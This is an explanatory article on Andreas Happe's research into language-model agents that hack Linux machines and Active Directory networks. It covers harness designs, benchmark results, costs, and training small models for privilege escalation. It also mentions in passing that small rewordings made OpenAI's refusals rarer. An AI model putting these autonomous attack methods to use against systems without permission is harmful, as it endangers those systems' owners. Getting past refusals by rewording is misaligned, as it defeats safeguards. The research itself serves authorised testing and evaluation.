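# Andreas Happe's research on language models as hackers

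## Happe's background and his first studies, 2022–2023

Andreas Happe is a penetration tester and security researcher in Vienna who studies whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can break into computer systems on their own. Penetration testers break into systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses before attackers do. Happe ran his first published experiment in 2023 with OpenAI's model GPT-3.5 and a single Linux machine, and has since moved on to simulated company networks. He did most of this work with Jürgen Cito of TU Wien, Vienna's technical university.

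Happe (2025), in *LLM Agents for Offensive Security*, calls the shortage of security testers chronic and growing, and gives it as the reason for his research. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, add that organisations seldom test their internal networks because the tests cost so much. A program that did the work cheaply would help these organisations, but it would also help anyone who wants to break in without permission. Happe has tried to measure how good such programs already are, which matters to both groups.

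Happe worked in security before he began studying language models as hackers. *Security & AI* (2025), GDG on Campus Vienna University of Technology's announcement of one of his talks, describes a career that alternated between research engineering at the Austrian Institute of Technology, lecturing at the university of applied sciences Technikum Wien, and penetration testing, which he now does freelance. On GitHub, where he publishes code as andreashappe, he lists work on quantum key distribution and secure cloud storage from his years at the institute. He also leads projects at OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community that writes free guidance on secure software. In *Andreas Happe*, his own profile on the Open Source Initiative's site, he complains that his profession typically shows how to attack systems but not how to protect them. He has been a doctoral researcher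 at TU Wien since 2022. The slides of his January 2026 talk, *LLMs for Offensive Security*, give that affiliation, and in May 2026 he was still reporting on the doctorate to netidee, the Austrian internet foundation's programme that funds it.

### One imagined test

In a hypothetical test, a furniture maker with two hundred employees hires a tester for a week and gives her an ordinary employee's laptop and login. The company assumes that some employee will eventually open a malicious attachment, and it wants to know how far an intruder could get from there. Testers call this *assumed breach*. She spends the first morning checking which machines respond and which folders she can read. In a shared folder, she finds a note with the password for an ordinary account on an old Linux server. The account has few rights, but the server is set up to let ordinary users run one program with administrator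 rights. She misuses that program to become *root*, the Linux administrator, who can do anything on the machine. Going from an ordinary account to full control of the same machine is called *privilege escalation*.

On the server she finds the login of someone in the IT department and uses it to reach other computers. The company manages its users, computers and permissions with Microsoft's *Active Directory*, which groups them into domains. A domain's administrator controls every computer in it, so the test ends once she gains that role, with a report on what to repair. She never needed a *zero-day*, a software flaw that has no fix yet. She learned much of her craft from *capture-the-flag* (CTF) challenges, exercises in which the player proves a break-in by finding a hidden string.

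If a language model takes her place, it can only produce text, so an ordinary program called the *harness* has to pass its commands to the target, return the results and keep the logs. An *agent* is a model that chooses actions in this way, receives their results and continues without a human deciding each step. A model's *context size* is the amount of text it can take into account at once, counted in word fragments called tokens. Researchers try agents out on a *testbed* of deliberately vulnerable machines. A testbed with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule is a *benchmark*, which they can use to compare models.

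### How human testers work

Happe began his doctorate by asking security testers what they do. For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve professionals by video, for an average of 55 minutes each. They attacked customers' systems for a living and had an average of nine years' experience. Six worked mainly on web applications, three in red teams (which imitate a determined attacker over weeks), two on company infrastructure and one on industrial equipment. Testers dislike discussing their methods with outsiders, so Happe and Cito first approached security firms, finalists of public hacking contests and conference visitors, and asked each interviewee to recommend others.

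The questions were open. Afterwards the authors labelled the transcripts separately, compared their labels and grouped them into recurring themes. They went on interviewing until two conversations in a row had added nothing about a speciality and three in a row nothing about what testers have in common, a point they reached with the twelfth. The interviewees described five kinds of assignment:

| Assignment | What the testers are after | People | Days | Covert |
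|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability assessment | Known flaws across many machines | 1 | 2–4 | Not usually |
| Penetration test | One application in depth, including unreported flaws | 1–2 | 5–10 | Optional |
| Internal network test | Control of the domain, from an assumed breach | 1–2 | 7–10 | Optional |
| Industrial systems test | Weaknesses in plant controls, in step with the customer | 1–2 | 7–10 | Never |
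| Red-teaming | A set mission, such as reaching one server, against active defenders | 3–4 | 30 or more | Always |

Happe and Cito's central finding is that the industry divides into security researchers and security practitioners, who look for different things. Researchers spend months or years on one product or technique. James Kettle, for example, worked for years on a single class of attack against websites. Practitioners may face a different application every week. They mostly search for bad configurations, exploit flaws others have published, and recognise new instances of familiar mistakes. One interviewee said, "you don't hunt for 0-days during an Active Directory assignment".

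Lack of time explains much of this. Fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input until something breaks, is a standard way to discover new flaws. But nobody can set it up, run it and analyse the results in the two to four days of a typical web assessment. A Google Scholar search for fuzzing web applications gave Happe and Cito some 23,000 results, yet only one of their twelve interviewees had hunted for flaws that way, and was moving to other work because fuzzing took too much time and computing power. Academic work of this sort therefore reaches practitioners late, after researchers have turned it into published flaws and tools. Time pressure also made interviewees happy to start with a login from the customer. They argued that someone would eventually fall for a phishing email, so it wasn't worth spending paid days to prove it.

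With limited time, testers decide where to look partly by using checklists, which firms mostly adapt from OWASP's public standards. These work well for web and mobile applications but badly for connected devices, which differ too much from one another. The web testers all combined a checklist with free exploration, which they said involved intuition; one described "some organ that tingles if an operation looks fishy". When Happe and Cito pressed them, the interviewees traced this intuition to their experience with earlier assignments, CTF challenges, repeat customers and their own past errors as programmers. They look for places where a system departs from their idea of how it should behave. They also rely on colleagues to catch what they have overlooked.

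Everyone used automated tools, usually many small ones, and several scorned products marketed as complete push-button tests. Two tasks stayed largely manual. Web testers spent most of their effort checking whether one user could get at another user's data, and network testers read through shared folders for revealing files. Both tasks require someone to judge what ordinary content means in a particular company. Fixed rules do this badly, so language models could plausibly help, although Happe and Cito gave them only a few lines in this paper.

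Twelve interviews can show which ways of working exist and how testers explain them, but not how common each one is. Eight interviewees named the same commercial scanner, for example, but this does not establish what share of the profession uses it. All twelve were men, and they worked roughly in Central Europe. Happe and Cito also relied on what testers said about their work and did not watch them do it. This matters most for intuition, because a tester finds flaws where he looks and may never hear of those he passed over, a bias Happe and Cito acknowledge. The contrast between researchers and practitioners is also limited, because the study admitted only people who work directly on customers' systems and had no comparable group of researchers. Happe and Cito excluded criminals on ethical grounds and argue from earlier analyses that ransomware gangs do a subset of what red teams do. That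 argument is reasonable, but the interviews provide no evidence for it. Outsiders cannot recheck the analysis because Happe and Cito withheld the transcripts to protect their sources in a small community.

The finding has limits, but if much professional hacking relies on published flaws and careless settings, a language model could do a good part of the job without discovering anything new. It would need to know many existing techniques and have some ability to recognize which one fits.

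### GPT-3.5 as planner and attacker

A first trial of that idea came in July 2023 with *Getting pwn'd by AI* (Happe and Cito, 2023), which presented the model as a sparring partner, a stand-in for the colleague a tester asks when stuck. In an earlier version, Happe and Cito wrote that they did not want to automate penetration testing, only to give the human a single place to ask questions. The final version omits that sentence, and its research question is how far language models can automate security testing. In the more striking of its two experiments, no human approved the commands.

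In the other experiment, which tested planning, Happe and Cito used AgentGPT and AutoGPT, two programs that have a language model split a goal into smaller tasks. They asked AgentGPT how to become administrator of an Active Directory domain and got a list of attack types that testers use in practice, including guessing passwords across many accounts and abusing badly set permissions. With a real company's consent, they then had AutoGPT plan a test of that company from the outside. It proposed scanning the network, gathering information about staff and sending them phishing emails. It searched the company's website and picked out possible recipients, but refused to scan or phish. Happe and Cito judged both plans realistic from their own professional experience, but carried out neither. The result is evidence that the models knew standard attack methods. It doesn't show whether a model could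 complete the steps on a live network, where some attempts lead nowhere.

For the experiment in acting, Happe and Cito wrote a short script as the harness and connected it to lin.security, a Linux machine built with deliberate weaknesses as a public practice target. The script had an ordinary user's login. It prompted GPT-3.5 to imagine being that user, trying to become root, and to give a command. It then ran the command and added the output to the next request, so that the model could use the result to choose its next command. Older output stayed in the request until the context was full. The limit was about 4,000 tokens, or some 3,000 English words, which a few long file listings can use up. At the end of each round, the script also asked the model which weaknesses the latest output pointed to and how to exploit them, which yielded further attacks to try.

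Happe and Cito report that the script "routinely" gained root access. Most often, GPT-3.5 asked which programs the ordinary user could run with administrator rights and then exploited one of them. Another frequent route was through accounts with outdated password storage. Happe and Cito used the logs to check whether the model's suggestions followed from anything it had seen, and often they did. After receiving the list of permitted programs, the model consistently proposed attacks that matched it. At other times it proposed well-known exploits for Linux in general without having examined the machine. Happe and Cito attributed the performance to pattern-matching, with no deeper understanding of the system, but still found it "eerie" to watch. They compared it to phoning a colleague who can see very little of the system but has firm ideas about systems of that kind.

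GPT-3.5 asked for and received a list of programs that run with their owner's rights, another common source of security problems on Linux, but did nothing useful with it. Exploiting such a program would have required remembering a finding and planning a few steps ahead, and the authors could not tell whether the model or their simple script was at fault. The model rarely made things up; when it did, it usually tried to run an attack script that did not exist. Single runs varied a good deal because the model tended to fixate on one aspect of the machine, but the results converged over tens of repetitions. Human testers have the same habit of fixating and, according to the interviews, lose it with experience. OpenAI's safeguards seldom interfered, and small changes in wording made refusals even rarer.

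It is unclear how often "routinely" means, because Happe and Cito published no success rate. They also did not test a human or an existing tool on the same machine for comparison. The follow-up by Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023), *Evaluating LLMs for Privilege-Escalation Scenarios*, named the prototype wintermute, and in the 2026 journal version Happe and colleagues say that it had succeeded only occasionally. The practice machine had been public since 2018, so GPT-3.5 may have seen written solutions to it in training. The experiment shows that a 2023 model in a very simple loop could sometimes take over a weak machine without human guidance, but it does not support an estimate of how often.

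The machine also limited what the results could show, because it had several weaknesses and an attacker needs only one. If a machine has five weaknesses and a model becomes root through the same one in all of twenty runs, its success rate is 100 per cent, but the runs provide almost no evidence about whether it could exploit the other four. A model that could exploit all five would get the same score. Happe and colleagues raise this objection to CTF machines in general, which typically contain more than one flaw and so make it hard to tell which kinds an attacker can handle. They therefore built their own benchmark, which in its journal version has twelve Linux machines, each secure except for a single weakness.

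## Language models attacking single Linux machines, 2023–2026

Happe and his colleagues developed wintermute into hackingBuddyGPT, open-source software that other researchers can build on. The project began on a rainy weekend when Happe wondered whether language models could hack systems, according to its website, HackingBuddyGPT's *LLMs x Security*. The site now advertises that security researchers can use language models "in 50 lines of code or less". In 2024 the project won a place in GitHub's accelerator, which gives open-source developers funding and mentoring. Happe and Cito were then running it with two master's students, Manuel Reinsperger and Diana Strauß, according to TU Wien Informatics' *HackingBuddyGPT Snatches a Seat in This Year’s GitHub Accelerator Program* (2024).

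The software keeps the first script's loop. The model gives a command, the harness runs it, and the result goes into the next request, until the model becomes root or runs out of rounds. The model can also have the harness try a username and password. Happe and colleagues extended the software to Windows with 18 lines of code, which only had to provide a connection because the model could already generate commands for attacking Windows.

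The way the harness stores earlier results determines what the model can take into account in each round. The simpler method keeps the raw history of commands and output, as in the first script. The alternative keeps a summary in the form of a list of facts. After every command, the harness gives the model the current list and the new output, and the model rewrites the list. This takes a second request per round but keeps the text short, at 432 tokens on average.

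### Twelve machines with one weakness each

Happe, Aaron Kaplan and Cito tested hackingBuddyGPT on twelve machines in a study they first posted in October 2023 and published in a journal in 2026 as *LLMs as Hackers*. All the machines' weaknesses are configuration mistakes. Three machines let the ordinary user run a program with too many rights. Six have a badly chosen or badly protected root password or key. Two let the user tamper with a scheduled task that runs as root. The last gives the user access to Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers, which is enough to take over the whole machine.

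Happe and colleagues drew these types from two hacking-training companies' courses, and two professional testers considered the selection typical of CTF challenges. Happe's team left out flaws in particular software versions because existing tools find many of those, whereas their interviewees mostly searched for bad configurations by hand.

They tried four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, and the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama3. The OpenAI models are closed-weight, so users can access them only through the company's service, while anyone can download and run the open-weight Llama3. In the main comparison, each model had 60 rounds per machine and a context size of about 8,000 tokens. A penetration tester with seven years' experience attacked the same machines, with roughly five minutes for each, internet access and a free choice of tools. The comparison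 also included two traditional programs for automatic privilege escalation, traitor and pwncat-cs. In further runs, the models received one hint per machine, for example that the root password might be reused. The tester got the same hints for the machines he or she had failed on the first time.

| Attacker | Solved without hints (of 12) | Solved with hints (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tester | 9 | 11 |
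| GPT-4-Turbo, summary | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, history | 4 | 8 |
| Llama3-70b, history | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, history | 2 | 6 |
| Llama3-8b, history | 0 | 2 |
| traitor | 2 | not tried |
| pwncat-cs | 1 | not tried |

With the summary, GPT-4-Turbo solved eight machines, double its unaided score. Happe and colleagues think this is because the model wrote down possible attacks as well as facts. In one logged example, it summarized a plain listing of programs and noted that one was unusual and worth trying. Weaker models did not benefit. GPT-3.5-Turbo still solved two machines, and Llama3-70b only one. GPT-4-Turbo also solved eight with the raw history when it had 120 rounds and its full context size of 128,000 tokens, but that was far more expensive. With more than 60,000 tokens of hacking reference material in the prompt, it solved only five. Happe and colleagues concluded that the material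 added little information the model didn't already have.

Hints helped every model, but some were more specific than others. Most named a type of weakness, as a checklist would, but those for the two scheduled tasks revealed the exact file or folder that the system regularly processed as root. The scores with hints therefore partly measure whether a model can exploit a weakness that someone else has found. Happe and colleagues also had a model generate hints by reading the output of a standard scanning script and proposing three lines of attack. This raised GPT-4-Turbo's score with the history from four to five. A cheaper combination, in which GPT-4-Turbo read the scan and GPT-3.5-Turbo carried out the attacks, also solved five.

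### Costs and failures

At July 2025 prices, GPT-4-Turbo with the summary cost $12.32 for all twelve machines, including the four on which it failed. Divided by eight successes, that is $1.54 per solved machine. Happe and colleagues valued the tester's hour at $53, an average salary, which comes to $5.89 for each of nine machines. At $159, their estimate of what a customer would pay for the hour, it comes to $17.67. With the raw history GPT-4-Turbo cost $5.45 per solved machine, almost as much as the salaried tester, because the harness sent the long record again with every request. The run with the full context size cost $11.43 per solved machine. (A slide from Happe's January 2026 talk puts $13.06 beside the score of eight, but in the paper that is the cost of a run with half the context size, which solved six.)

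These sums cover only the model's tokens and the tester's hour. They show that the model's share of the work was cheap, but they are a weaker guide to the cost of a whole test because they leave out setting up the harness and checking its results.

In the logs, the models often failed for reasons other than a lack of hacking knowledge. GPT-3.5-Turbo repeatedly printed a file containing the root password, extracted the password and searched for it in the same file, but never tried to log in with it. All the models repeated commands with trivial changes and ignored error messages, even when the message meant that the attack was right and only a detail of the command was wrong. Llama3-8b had a more basic problem with formatting, and gave a correctly formed answer in only 218 of 720 rounds. Just over half of its rounds included a file search, often nearly identical to an earlier one. A repair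 routine in the harness raised the share of usable commands to 62 per cent, so bad formatting alone cannot explain why the model solved nothing.

Scheduled tasks caused a different problem, because an attacker has to change something, wait for the system to run the task and then come back. GPT-4-Turbo, with the summary and a hint, made the right change in round 27. It spent the next 30 rounds on other scheduled tasks and became root only when a routine search for common weaknesses turned up the opening it had created. Happe and colleagues could not tell whether the model connected the opening with its earlier change. The human tester set up a file that would change once the task had run, and watched it. The harder of the two scheduled-task machines remained unsolved, although the tester came close with the hint.

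The models made some of the same mistakes as beginners. GPT-4-Turbo tried to exploit every program that runs with root privileges, including harmless ones found on almost any Linux system. An experienced tester recognises and skips those, but novices whom Happe and colleagues watched on the same machines also tried them all.

### Was GPT-4-Turbo comparable to a human?

Happe and colleagues call GPT-4-Turbo's performance comparable to that of human testers. The model succeeded on eight of the twelve machines and the human tester on nine. These scores are close, but they come from one tester and one run per setting, and Happe and Cito later advised researchers to do at least five runs. Even if the machines were a random sample of such weaknesses, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's success rate would run from about 39 to 86 per cent, so a model much worse than the tester, or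 a better one, could have scored eight.

The human baseline is uncertain too. One of the tester's nine successes came from recognising a root password that had appeared on an earlier machine. Five minutes per machine is also little time for a person, while the model could use all its rounds. The tester and the model had similar totals but different abilities. The model found a reused password that the tester missed, while the tester exploited a login key and a scheduled task that the model missed. The study is good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo beat the two traditional tools on these machines, but much weaker evidence that it had caught up with professionals.

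### Small models on a tester's own hardware

Newer models have since surpassed these scores. In *Post-Training Local LLM Agents for Linux Privilege Escalation with Verifiable Rewards*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) ran each of the same twelve scenarios ten times per model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 became root within 20 rounds in all 120 runs, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, did so in 119. Neither model had hints about individual machines. The benchmark no longer separates strong models, but it is still hard for models small enough to run on a single graphics card.

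Testers have reason to want small models that run locally, because an agent's requests to a cloud model send the provider passwords, configuration files and other details of the customer's systems. Two studies from Happe's group tried to make small models good enough, one by improving the harness and the other by training the model.

In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) compared logs of small models with those of GPT-4-Turbo. The small models had six recurring problems: they explored without a plan, repeated commands, invented actions that the harness did not offer, ignored output, wrote needlessly complicated commands and did not know certain attacks. To address these problems, the researchers added five known techniques to the harness, hackingBuddyGPT. The model reasons in writing before it chooses a command, follows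 a checklist of common weaknesses and analyses each result before moving on. The harness shortens the history and looks up relevant passages in hacking references.

Each setting had three runs of up to 40 rounds per machine, and a machine counted as solved if any of the three succeeded. Llama 3.1 8B, a later version of the model that had solved nothing unaided, shows how the techniques and the hints worked together:

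| Llama 3.1 8B | Without hints (of 12) | With hints (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hackingBuddyGPT | 1 | 2 |
| With the five techniques | 2 | 8 |

Neither addition helped much alone. With both, the 70-billion-parameter version solved ten machines. Probst and colleagues note that the small model's score of eight equals that of GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model, with hints. But GPT-4o used the plain harness, so the comparison does not show that the small model would match GPT-4o if both had the same help. GPT-4o mini, the only OpenAI model given the techniques, solved nine machines with hints and five without.

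Probst and colleagues tested every workable combination of techniques on Llama 3.1 8B with hints. Analysing each result helped most. Alone, it raised the score to six machines, and all ten of the best combinations included it. Adding written reasoning and the reference texts was enough to reach eight, without the checklist or the shortened history. These scores count the best of three runs, so a single run would usually solve fewer machines. With the combination that reached eight, the model solved three of the machines in only one of three runs.

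The authors conclude that small models have more trouble finding weaknesses than exploiting them. Without hints, no model they tested, including GPT-4o, searched files for passwords, a standard check for human testers, partly because the checklist did not mention it. In other cases the models had the evidence but missed its meaning. On one machine, for example, they all listed the exploitable program but then concentrated on common, harmless ones. The remedies also caused new errors. Llama 3.1 8B took a hint about "bad" programs as a warning not to touch them, and the reference texts led models to call tools that the target did not have.

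Normann and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, on artificial practice machines. Ten generators each produced machines with one type of weakness and random usernames, passwords and file locations. The generators excluded the passwords, file names and other details that would have given away the benchmark's answers. The researchers also left out Docker so that the benchmark would include one type of attack the model had never practised.

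In the first of two training stages, the model learned to imitate recordings of successful attacks by DeepSeek V4 Flash. Normann and colleagues compared recordings in which DeepSeek had to find the weakness itself with recordings in which its prompt contained the solution. A model trained on the first kind solved 73.2 per cent of 500 runs on fresh practice machines, against 65.2 per cent for one trained on the second. This fits the idea that small models need to learn how to search, but DeepSeek's extended reasoning was switched on only when it worked without the solution, which could also explain the difference.

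In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attacked practice machines and received a reward when it succeeded. A program checked whether it had become root, so no person or other model had to judge the attempt. This check is why the paper's title calls the rewards verifiable. Faster successes earned larger rewards, which discouraged long, aimless searches.

The original Qwen3 4B became root within 20 rounds in 40.8 per cent of the 120 benchmark runs. The first stage of training raised this to 79.2 per cent and the second to 93.3. Within five rounds, the trained model succeeded in 78.3 per cent of runs, compared with 66.7 for Claude Opus 4.7. Training also made the model less dependent on the wording of its instructions. In a separate check with three versions of the system prompt, the original model's success rate varied between 21.7 and 42.1 per cent, while the trained model's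 stayed between 88.3 and 91.7.

Each success cost about 0.2 cents on a consumer graphics card, compared with 17.6 cents for Claude, so the final training run, which cost $121, would pay for itself after roughly 700 successes. The $121 excludes the cost of collecting the recordings and of all the trial runs. A tester could run the finished model on a desktop computer but would probably not train it on one, because the reinforcement learning needed four data-centre processors for about eleven and a half hours.

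The scores of the two studies are not directly comparable. Normann and colleagues let a model issue several commands per round (nine in the first round of one recorded success) and report a success rate over ten runs per machine, while Probst and colleagues report the best of three. The 93.3 per cent score also does not mean that a small model outperforms people. An early version of the paper noted that its model exceeded the human tester's 75 per cent, but the current version warns that the tester had a different amount of time and different tools, and that a fair comparison would need a matched study.

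The trained model succeeded in 93.3 per cent of 120 runs. Its eight remaining failures were all among its ten attempts on the Docker machine, a type it had not practised. In one failed run described in the paper, it detected its access to Docker in the first round. It became root inside containers but never on the machine itself, and repeated the same unsuccessful steps until the rounds ran out. The models of Probst and colleagues had struggled to find weaknesses, whereas this one found the weakness but could not complete an unfamiliar attack or recover when its first attempts failed. Ten runs on one machine are a small sample, but they are the study's most direct test of whether the training carries over to new types of weakness, and the result is poor. Every machine in the benchmark can be broken into, so the study does not show what the model would do on a secure one, where a good tester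 eventually stops and reports finding nothing.

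## Attacks on company networks and the problem of measuring them, 2025–2026

In the imagined test of the furniture maker, taking over the Linux server was only an early step towards controlling the domain. Happe and Cito gave language models the larger task of controlling a domain in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, first posted in February 2025.

The target was GOAD (Game of Active Directory), a practice network that the security firm Orange Cyberdefense maintains. It has five Windows servers in three domains, about 30 users and dozens of possible attack routes. Every few minutes, background programs imitate employees using the network, because some attacks only work when users are active. The agent started on a Linux machine inside the network, with the usual attack tools and a list of likely usernames but no password. Its instructions listed the addresses it could attack and prohibited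 trying large numbers of passwords against live logins, which in a real company would lock accounts and alert the defenders.

### A planner and a disposable executor

An attack on several machines produces far more output than an attack on one, and a single loop like hackingBuddyGPT's would have to carry all of it from round to round. Happe and Cito therefore split their new agent, Cochise, into a planner and an executor. The planner keeps the long-term task list, a tree of tasks, subtasks and findings. The tree comes from PentestGPT, a 2023 system in which a human carried out the commands the model suggested. The planner picks the next task and writes down the information the executor needs. The executor turns the task into commands and receives the results, for at most ten rounds. It then reports to the planner, which updates the list. The harness discards the executor and its history,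 and starts a new one for the next task.

The planner used o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, and the executor used the cheaper GPT-4o. Discarding the executor keeps its context short, and a researcher can resume an old attack from the saved list. But the next executor receives only the information the planner passes on. In a typical failure, one executor captured a password hash, a scrambled form of a password. The planner then instructed the next executor to crack the hash but didn't include it, so that executor had to search the disk for a copy or capture it again. Each executor also had to learn the more awkward tools from scratch.

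In six two-hour runs, the agent took over one to three accounts per run, for a total of 11 takeovers of five different accounts. Happe and Cito reported no takeover of a whole domain. On average, 6.5 promising leads were still open when each run ended, so longer runs might have achieved more.

The agent was good at reading through shared folders for revealing files, a task the interviewed testers had described as tedious. Whenever it analysed a certain script there, it found the login inside. An ordinary vulnerability scanner might list such a file but wouldn't use its contents in the next attack. The agent also recognised that the usernames came from *Game of Thrones*, and it made up passwords to match, much as a human tester might try the name of a nearby lake.

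Of the agent's commands, 35.9 per cent were invalid. One password-cracking program failed in 94 per cent of calls because the agent gave it hashes in the wrong format. Clear error messages usually let the executor correct itself, and when it couldn't, the planner's stronger model often suggested a way round the problem. But the planner got stuck at least once in every run, ordering the same task more than five times in a row.

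A run cost $23.16 on average, or $11.58 an hour, and the planner accounted for 94 per cent of that. Happe and Cito put the cost per compromised account at $17.47, the mean of six figures ranging from $4.65 to $35.68. Dividing the total cost by the 11 compromised accounts gives $12.63. They compare the hourly cost with a tester's salary of about $53 an hour, but no human attacked GOAD under the same conditions, so the study doesn't show how much a tester would have achieved for that money.

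The journal version added four configurations: GPT-4o alone, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, and the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. According to Happe and Cito's replication report, they repeated each configuration until two runs in a row produced no new accounts or leads. The slowest configuration needed six runs, so they gave every configuration six. Happe writes in his project notes, mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, that Gemini-2.5-Flash did worse than the o1 pairing but cost only about $2 an hour. DeepSeek-V3 cost about 10 cents an hour but took over few accounts.

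### What the field was measuring

GOAD has no complete list of its weaknesses, so Happe and Cito could count compromised accounts but could not say what share of the possible attacks the agent had found. Other groups had similar problems. In *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) reviewed 19 papers that described 18 prototypes, three of them their own. All 18 evaluations reported success rates, but only six tracked the agent's progress towards success. About half gave costs, and seven counted invalid commands. Sixteen prototypes attacked single machines and only two a network.

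Many of the tests used CTF challenges, which include many tasks that penetration testers rarely do. Only 19 of the 200 tasks in the NYU CTF dataset, for example, are penetration tests of web applications. Others involve breaking ciphers or doing forensics, the reconstruction of past events from digital traces, which companies usually leave to other specialists. Such tasks suit the security researchers in Happe and Cito's interview study better than the practitioners. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, examined 81 papers and concluded that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate what agents can do in the real world.

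Richard Fang and colleagues had gone further in 2024, calling existing benchmarks "toy problems" in papers on agents that exploit software flaws. They built their own benchmark from CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known flaws. Happe and Cito reply that Fang's group never defined the term "toy problems". It might fit benchmarks that include basic operations such as reading or writing a file, as two of the reviewed ones do. But the NYU dataset and Cybench, another CTF collection, also draw partly on CVEs, so Happe and Cito consider them comparable to Fang's benchmark. Their reply addresses where the tasks come from but not which are harder, since the catalogue contains both easy and difficult flaws. Fang's tasks also had one target each, so they too left out attacks that spread from machine to machine.

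Solutions to public tasks can also end up in a model's training data. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents scored 14.4 per cent on the reused NYU challenges and 6.3 per cent in live competitions. Memorised solutions could explain the gap, but so could harder challenges in the live events. More direct evidence comes from a second result, in which web search raised an agent's score from 12.59 to 24.07 per cent and several of its answers came from published solutions.

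Some researchers test models only on flaws that became public after the model's training ended. Happe and Cito object that knowledge of a flaw can circulate before its official publication, and that this rule excludes the old weaknesses still common in company networks. They would rather randomise usernames, passwords and file locations for every test. They also recommend canaries, unique strings that help reveal later whether a benchmark has entered a model's training data.

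GOAD is public and its names are fixed, so a model may have learned about it in training. In 2025, Happe and Cito searched their logs for cases where the agent used something it had not yet discovered, such as a known GOAD password, and found none. This check would catch a model that used a memorized password, but probably not one whose training only made it favor attacks that tend to work on GOAD. The risk has since grown because Happe and Cito put their complete attack logs online, where developers could collect them to train later models. Their 2026 paper on Cochise describes no similar check.

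Many benchmarks also break an attack into separate steps. On a real network, an exploit such as EternalBlue, a famous attack on Windows, can fail by chance or crash the machine it targets. A crash blocks every later step that needs that machine. An agent that does well on separate steps may still be poor at deciding what to do after a crash, or at combining small findings. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that on a challenge with several linked flaws, 83.3 per cent of attempts stalled before completing the chain. None of the 18 testbeds in the review had a defender who reacted to the attack.

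Finally, a yes-or-no score gives an agent that completes nine of ten steps the same zero as one that completes none. Tracking the steps is difficult. Some benchmarks list expected commands, so an agent that uses a newer tool may get no credit. Cybench has an optional mode in which the agent answers a question about each step, but the questions also guide it. Happe and Cito recommend defining each step by its result, whatever tool the agent used.

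Yes-or-no scores can also overstate agents' hacking ability. Milner and colleagues audited 1,435 attempts on 240 CTF challenges to see how the agents had obtained the hidden strings. Depending on the benchmark, they found evidence of a real exploit for only 62 to 87 per cent of the strings. In other cases the agent had, for example, read an exposed string or recalled it from training. Language models did most of the judging, but security researchers who rechecked a sample agreed with 93.5 per cent of the verdicts that a solution was genuine.

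### The authors' own experiments

The review ends with a long list of recommendations. Happe and Cito's own studies meet some of them:

| Recommendation | Linux study | Active Directory study | Cochise paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least five runs per setting | One | Six | Five |
| An open-weight model | Yes | Only in the journal version | None in the reported results |
| A human or automated baseline | Both | Neither | Neither |
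| Attacks across several machines | No | Yes | Yes |
| A measure of partial progress | Analysis of the logs | Accounts and open leads | Accounts and domains |

The most serious gap in the network studies is the lack of a baseline. Without results from a tester given the same two hours, or from an existing tool, readers can't judge whether 11 accounts in six runs is a good result. The advice to do at least five runs is also weakly supported, because Happe and Cito derived it from the average number of runs in the reviewed papers. That average reflects what researchers usually do and is little evidence of how many runs a reliable result requires.

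### Cochise and the end of GOAD as a hard test

Happe and Cito's *Cochise* (2026) presents a slimmed-down version of their harness. It has 630 lines of code, compared with 1,822 to 9,100 in the core parts of three rival systems. They wanted a small, readable program that researchers could use to compare models and record results in the same way, rather than the strongest attacker. The planner and the executor remain, and both can now store findings and compromised accounts in a shared knowledge component.

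They ran two newer models on GOAD, five times each:

| Model | Accounts per hour | Cost per hour | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 15.77 | $1.75 | $0.11 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | 37.75 | $21.35 | $0.74 |

Each model took over at least one domain in all five of its runs and all three domains in three of them. Claude was faster, but Gemini got equally far at about a twelfth of the hourly cost. With so few runs, equal scores are weak evidence that the models are equally reliable, because three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 23 to 88 per cent.

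That July, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) made a larger claim about the same improvement. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, they write that the newer models improved Cochise's success rates by a factor of 16 to 25. They credit this figure to the Cochise paper but give no baseline, and the August 2026 version of that paper doesn't contain the figure. It can't refer to the share of runs that compromised an account, because every run in 2025 had already done so. Accounts per hour is a more plausible measure, but it only partly fits. The 2025 runs with o1 and GPT-4o took over about 0.95 accounts per hour. Gemini's rate is about 17 times that, which is within the range, but Claude's is about 40 times.

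Counting accounts per hour also exaggerates the change in skill. Once an agent controls a domain's central server, it can copy the stored credentials of all the domain's users, so a single success may add many accounts to the count. The harness also changed between the two studies, and Happe and Cito did not rerun the old models in the new version. They attribute the attacking ability to the models because the harness is so small. The models probably do account for most of the gain, but the experiment can't separate their effect from the harness's. The clearest evidence of progress is that the 2025 agent collected a few accounts, while the 2026 models often took the entire network.

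Happe and Cito found the improvement especially concerning and now say that GOAD leaves little room to measure further progress. They compare it to the badly maintained network of a small or medium-sized company, with common weaknesses and no barriers between machines. They suggest harder testbeds with fewer weaknesses, several separate layers or active defenders. In two of its five runs, each model still compromised fewer than three domains, so GOAD can still be used to compare reliability. It also remains useful for testing cheaper models, but can no longer measure the limits of the best ones.

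### Do elaborate harnesses still matter?

If a 630-line program is enough to take over GOAD, researchers may be wasting time on larger ones. Happe and Cito expect models to need less help as they improve, but they also found that a harness can be too simple. In trial runs with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness for programming tasks, a model broke into GOAD but did not get through the later stages. They call this an observation about one model with one harness.

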